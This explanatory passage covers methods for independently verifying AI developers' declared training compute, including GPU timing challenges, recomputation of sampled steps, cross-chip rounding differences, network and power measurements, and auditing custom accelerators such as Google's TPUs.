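Monfared and colleagues looked for a way to measure a GPU's activity without trusting its counters. An outside computer sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer. If the GPU is busy with other work, the answer takes longer.

The researchers built four kinds of test. In the first, the GPU searches for a number that meets a mathematical condition, a task that thousands of its cores can share. The second is a long chain of squarings, each needing the previous result. The third consists of large matrix multiplications, which use the same hardware units as AI training. The fourth checks the GPU's fast memory. The tester fills much of it with random data, then, at an unpredictable time, asks for a calculation that needs those data. If the operator has moved the data out to make room for a model, the answer comes late.

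The researchers ran the tests on two Nvidia GPUs, the older T4 and the H100, while the GPUs were also running language models. Larger models generally delayed the answers more. In the memory test, the researchers placed 60 gigabytes of data on an H100. The calculation took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data were in the host computer's memory instead of the GPU's. A model with 72 billion parameters pushed some of the data out of the GPU's memory, which caused a visible delay.

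These results are promising for detecting activity, but a delay shows only that a chip is busy at that moment, not how many operations it has performed over three months. Monfared and colleagues also ran the tests alongside inference rather than training, and didn't measure how often the tests would give a false alarm.

The first three tests also use extra power and slow the model down. The memory test uses little power, but it takes up 60 gigabytes, most of an H100's memory, so it is impractical on a chip that is training a model. It might be more useful for confirming that chips an operator has declared idle are idle.

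The experiments did not cover TPU, Trainium or AMD chips, and the researchers wrote the tests in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. The matrix and memory tests would probably be the easiest to transfer, since nearly all large training chips have matrix units and fast memory. Someone would still have to rewrite them and measure the normal response times for each chip.

### Recomputing samples of the training

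An auditor can also check the training instead of the chip. According to Ansari, Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips regularly save snapshots of the model during training. The chip's firmware would compute a hash of each snapshot, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would later pick some chips, examine their records and check whether the declared training leads from one snapshot to the next. The idea builds on an earlier scheme called Proof-of-Learning.

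An auditor needs to repeat only a small part of the training. Suppose a run of 10²⁵ operations has a million equal steps. A cluster of 64 H100s at 40% utilisation could repeat one step in under seven minutes and 300 randomly chosen steps in about a day and a half. If 1% of the recorded steps were false, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If only a few steps were false, the sample would probably miss them, so the auditor should also repeat the steps in which the model changed unusually sharply.

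If the samples match, the auditor can take the model's size from the snapshots and the number of tokens from the data records, then use the architecture-based method, which works for any chip. This approach misses compute that left no trace in the model's updates. If a developer generated ten practice answers for each one it trained on, repeating the training steps would not detect the compute used to generate the other nine.

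Recomputation also requires access to the model and its training data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Shavit suggests doing it on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Ansari rates the approach as requiring R&D, partly because nobody has yet developed a protocol that is both efficient and provably secure.

### Why another chip gives slightly different numbers

Recomputation is complicated because chips can give different results for the same calculation. Floating-point numbers have limited precision, so chips round after most additions, and the order of the additions can change the sum. Badash and colleagues give the example of 65,504 − 65,504 + 1 in 16-bit numbers. Subtracting first gives 0, and adding 1 gives 1. If the chip adds −65,504 and 1 first, it rounds the result to −65,504 because the format can't represent −65,503, so the final result is 0.

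Even two generations of Nvidia GPUs can add numbers differently. The A100's generation adds the first eight products to the running total before the other eight, while the H100's generation adds all 16 in one stage and keeps an extra bit of precision. In one small test, an A100 returned 0.0020 and an L40S returned 0. Over a long training run, such differences can accumulate and produce a different model.

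TPUs have the same problem. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (Pazienza, 2026) tested AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, on two TPU generations, three Nvidia GPUs and a CPU. AlphaFold 3 generates several candidate structures and ranks them. With identical inputs, settings and random seeds, switching from a TPU v5e to a v6e changed the top-ranked candidate in 18% of 300 predictions. The structures barely changed, and the ranking changed mostly among candidates with nearly equal scores.

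Recompiling the program on the same TPU generation never changed the top-ranked candidate. An auditor with the same kind of TPU as the developer might therefore get results much closer to the developer's. But Pazienza ran a finished model on one chip at a time. In training, thousands of chips add up their results, and how the developer divides the work among them also affects the rounding.

Researchers have tried four ways around the problem. In Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), the developer rounds intermediate results, which removes most small differences between chips. Two chips can still round a value differently when it lies close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, so the developer saves its rounding decisions for the auditor to follow. Badash and colleagues, including two of those three researchers, note that storing these decisions takes a lot of space.

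Another solution is to make every chip add in the same order. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a software library that does this. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used it to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 H100s. Anyone can repeat any step of the training on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary CPU and get exactly the same result. Nobody could repeat the whole run on one machine, so Gensyn, the company behind the model, wants many volunteers to check individual steps.

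This exactness made training about five times slower than with ordinary software. If the slowdown were the same on a full Ironwood pod, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take almost two years instead of four and a half months. Training the model took only about 4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/2,500 of the EU's threshold. RepOps is also proprietary and does not support TPUs or Trainium chips.

Donaghy and colleagues reduced the slowdown by training largely with 8-bit integers. Adding integers needs no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't change the result unless the total overflows. This might suit the TPU v6e, which is fastest with 8-bit integers. But the training that is easiest to recompute would then use integer operations, which the AI Act, read literally, doesn't count.

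The third approach lets the developer train normally and has the auditor's computer imitate the original chip. Badash and colleagues worked out how the matrix units in three generations of Nvidia GPUs add and round. Their CPU program matched the GPUs' results exactly in 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices. The program covers only matrix multiplication so far, not a whole training step, and the auditor has to know which GPU the developer used. Because a CPU is much slower than a GPU, the approach is practical only for checking samples of the computation.

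*Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) does the same for three generations of AMD chips, with 10 million sets of test numbers. Imitating a custom chip would require access to one. Researchers can rent a TPU or a Trainium, but OpenAI and Meta don't offer their chips to outsiders, so an auditor would need the companies' help. Badash and colleagues also relied on instructions that control Nvidia's matrix units directly, and a cloud customer may not have equally direct control over a TPU.

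The most recent approach adds numbers exactly, so the result doesn't depend on the order of addition or the make of chip. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) relies on the low precision of 4-bit numbers. In one set of matrix multiplications, the chip's 32-bit running total needed no rounding for over 99% of the results. The software quickly checks whether rounding was unnecessary and, where it can't be sure, calculates the result exactly in another way.

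With this method, an AMD MI350X and an Nvidia GB200 produced identical models after 200 training steps. For larger inputs, training this way on the AMD chip was 12% to 61% slower than ordinary 4-bit training, a much smaller slowdown than in OPEN-1B. The comparison between makes covered only two merchant GPUs and one model with 8 billion parameters. To use this method, a custom chip would have to support the same 4-bit format and return exact sums when no rounding is needed.

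A compute check may not need exact agreement, because the auditor mainly has to confirm that a model of the declared size processed roughly the declared number of tokens. An auditor looking for secret training on harmful data has to explain every difference, since the developer might have changed only a few steps. Badash and colleagues warn, however, that nobody has shown that accepting a close match is safe against a dishonest developer.

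Monfared and colleagues propose using rounding differences as a fingerprint, since they are the same for GPUs of one model but differ between models. If a developer declares a run on TPU v6e chips, for example, such a fingerprint could help confirm the chip type.

### Network traffic and electricity

Measurements taken outside the chip depend less on its design. When many chips train one model, they have to exchange results regularly, which produces recognisable network traffic. Programs that classify workloads combine data on this traffic with data on power use and how busy the chips and their memory are. In one study that Ansari cites, such programs identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures.

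Network traffic can help an auditor decide which chips worked on the same model, which affects whether to add their operations together. But it doesn't show how many operations they performed, and it is a weaker signal when the training method needs little communication. In the INTELLECT-1 run, for example, the participating computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

The auditor would probably need new example data for custom accelerators, because a classifier that recognises training on GPUs may not recognise it on TPUs. The auditor may also need different equipment, because much of a TPU pod's traffic runs over Google's own links, which an instrument for ordinary data-centre networks might miss. Google could supply the measurements itself, but they would then come from the company under review, as the declared compute does.

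Power is easier to measure independently. But Kimpson and colleagues conclude, from a mathematical model and tests on Nvidia's A100, that power readings alone only weakly constrain estimates of how much a machine has computed.

### When one company fills every role

The same company may design a custom accelerator, run the data centre, train the model and report the compute used. Google does all four when it trains a model on its own TPUs. The next table shows the sources of the numbers in a compute estimate under three arrangements.

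| Input | OpenAI on rented Nvidia GPUs | Anthropic on rented Trainium chips | Google on its own TPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated speed | Nvidia | Amazon | Google |
| Number of chips and running time | Cloud company | Amazon | Google |
| Utilisation | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| Model size and number of tokens | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |

The developer supplies the information in the last two rows in every case, so self-reporting isn't unique to custom chips. Google's arrangement also has no outside source for the first two rows. A developer that owns its Nvidia GPUs and runs its own data centre is in between, because only the rated speed comes from another company.

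A company gains most from an inaccurate figure when its model is close to a threshold, because a small change in reported utilisation could determine whether the AI Act's presumption applies. When two assumptions are defensible, even an honest company may prefer the one that gives the lower total.

### Specifications and auditors

Published specifications solve part of the problem when outsiders can rent the chip. If Google stated only half of a TPU's true speed, a customer whose program reached 60% of the true speed would calculate a utilisation of 120% and know that something was wrong. Google also has a commercial reason not to understate the speed of a product it sells. Customers can't run this check on chips that only their owner uses. For those chips, a regulator could ask the design partner, such as Broadcom, for the specifications, or require the owner to let an independent laboratory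 test a few chips.

Auditors need more than a chip's speed rating to recompute its results. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) notes that manufacturers have no common standard for how their matrix units behave. The shared specification for the 4-bit format in CertiSum leaves rounding and the order of additions to each manufacturer. To make recomputation easier, designers would have to publish those details too, or give them to auditors in confidence.

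An outside auditor could compare the developer's report with records the company made for other purposes. The cluster's scheduling system shows which chips a job used and for how long, and saved snapshots of the model show its size. These records exist for both GPUs and custom chips. However, the auditor still depends on the company for complete records. TPU experts are also likely to have worked for or with Google.

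Physical inspections can reduce that dependence, and Ansari rates them as deployable now. Inspectors can count racks and compare the number of chips with the number declared, but inspections take a lot of work and can't provide continuous monitoring. Ansari also describes a framework for AI audits with four levels of assurance. The highest level includes inspections at short notice and destructive testing of sample hardware, but the framework's creators say this level isn't yet feasible.

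The equipment an auditor uses can also be a weak point. If the auditor repeats parts of Google's training on TPUs in Google's cloud, Google controls the machines used to check its declared compute. Methods that let other makes of chip reproduce a TPU's results would remove this problem, so they would be particularly valuable for custom hardware.

### Comparing purchases, power and architecture

A chip supplier may also have records of a developer's purchases. Broadcom knows how many TPUs it has sold to Google, which gives an upper limit on the computing Google can do with them, but that limit is far too high to check the compute declared for a single model. A million Ironwoods running for 90 days at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers would perform about 7 × 10²⁷ operations. A model could exceed the EU's threshold with about 0.14% of that.

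The comparison is much more useful for a single cluster. Suppose a developer says it trained a model on 256 Ironwoods for 90 days. Even at full 8-bit speed the whole time, the chips would perform only 9.2 × 10²⁴ operations, so the model can't have reached 10²⁵ on them. An auditor could accept this without knowing the utilisation, once it had confirmed the number of chips, their rated speed and the running time. For a full pod over the same period, the maximum is 3.3 × 10²⁶, which is above both the EU's threshold and the American states', so the auditor would need better evidence of what the chips did.

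Electricity use can help confirm the number of chips. At about 1,700 watts per chip, a full Ironwood pod should draw around 16 megawatts. If a meter on the cluster showed 30 megawatts, the operator would have to explain the difference. The reading would be more convincing if the meter belonged to the regulator or the electricity company.

An auditor can also compare the architecture-based estimate with the hardware-based one. If the developer rents its chips, agreement between the two is good evidence, because another company reports the chip-hours. If Google supplies all the numbers for both estimates, agreement mainly rules out mistakes. An auditor can strengthen the comparison by measuring the model's size from a snapshot and taking the number of chips from Broadcom's sales and an inspection. But only Google's records show how it divided the chips' time between models.
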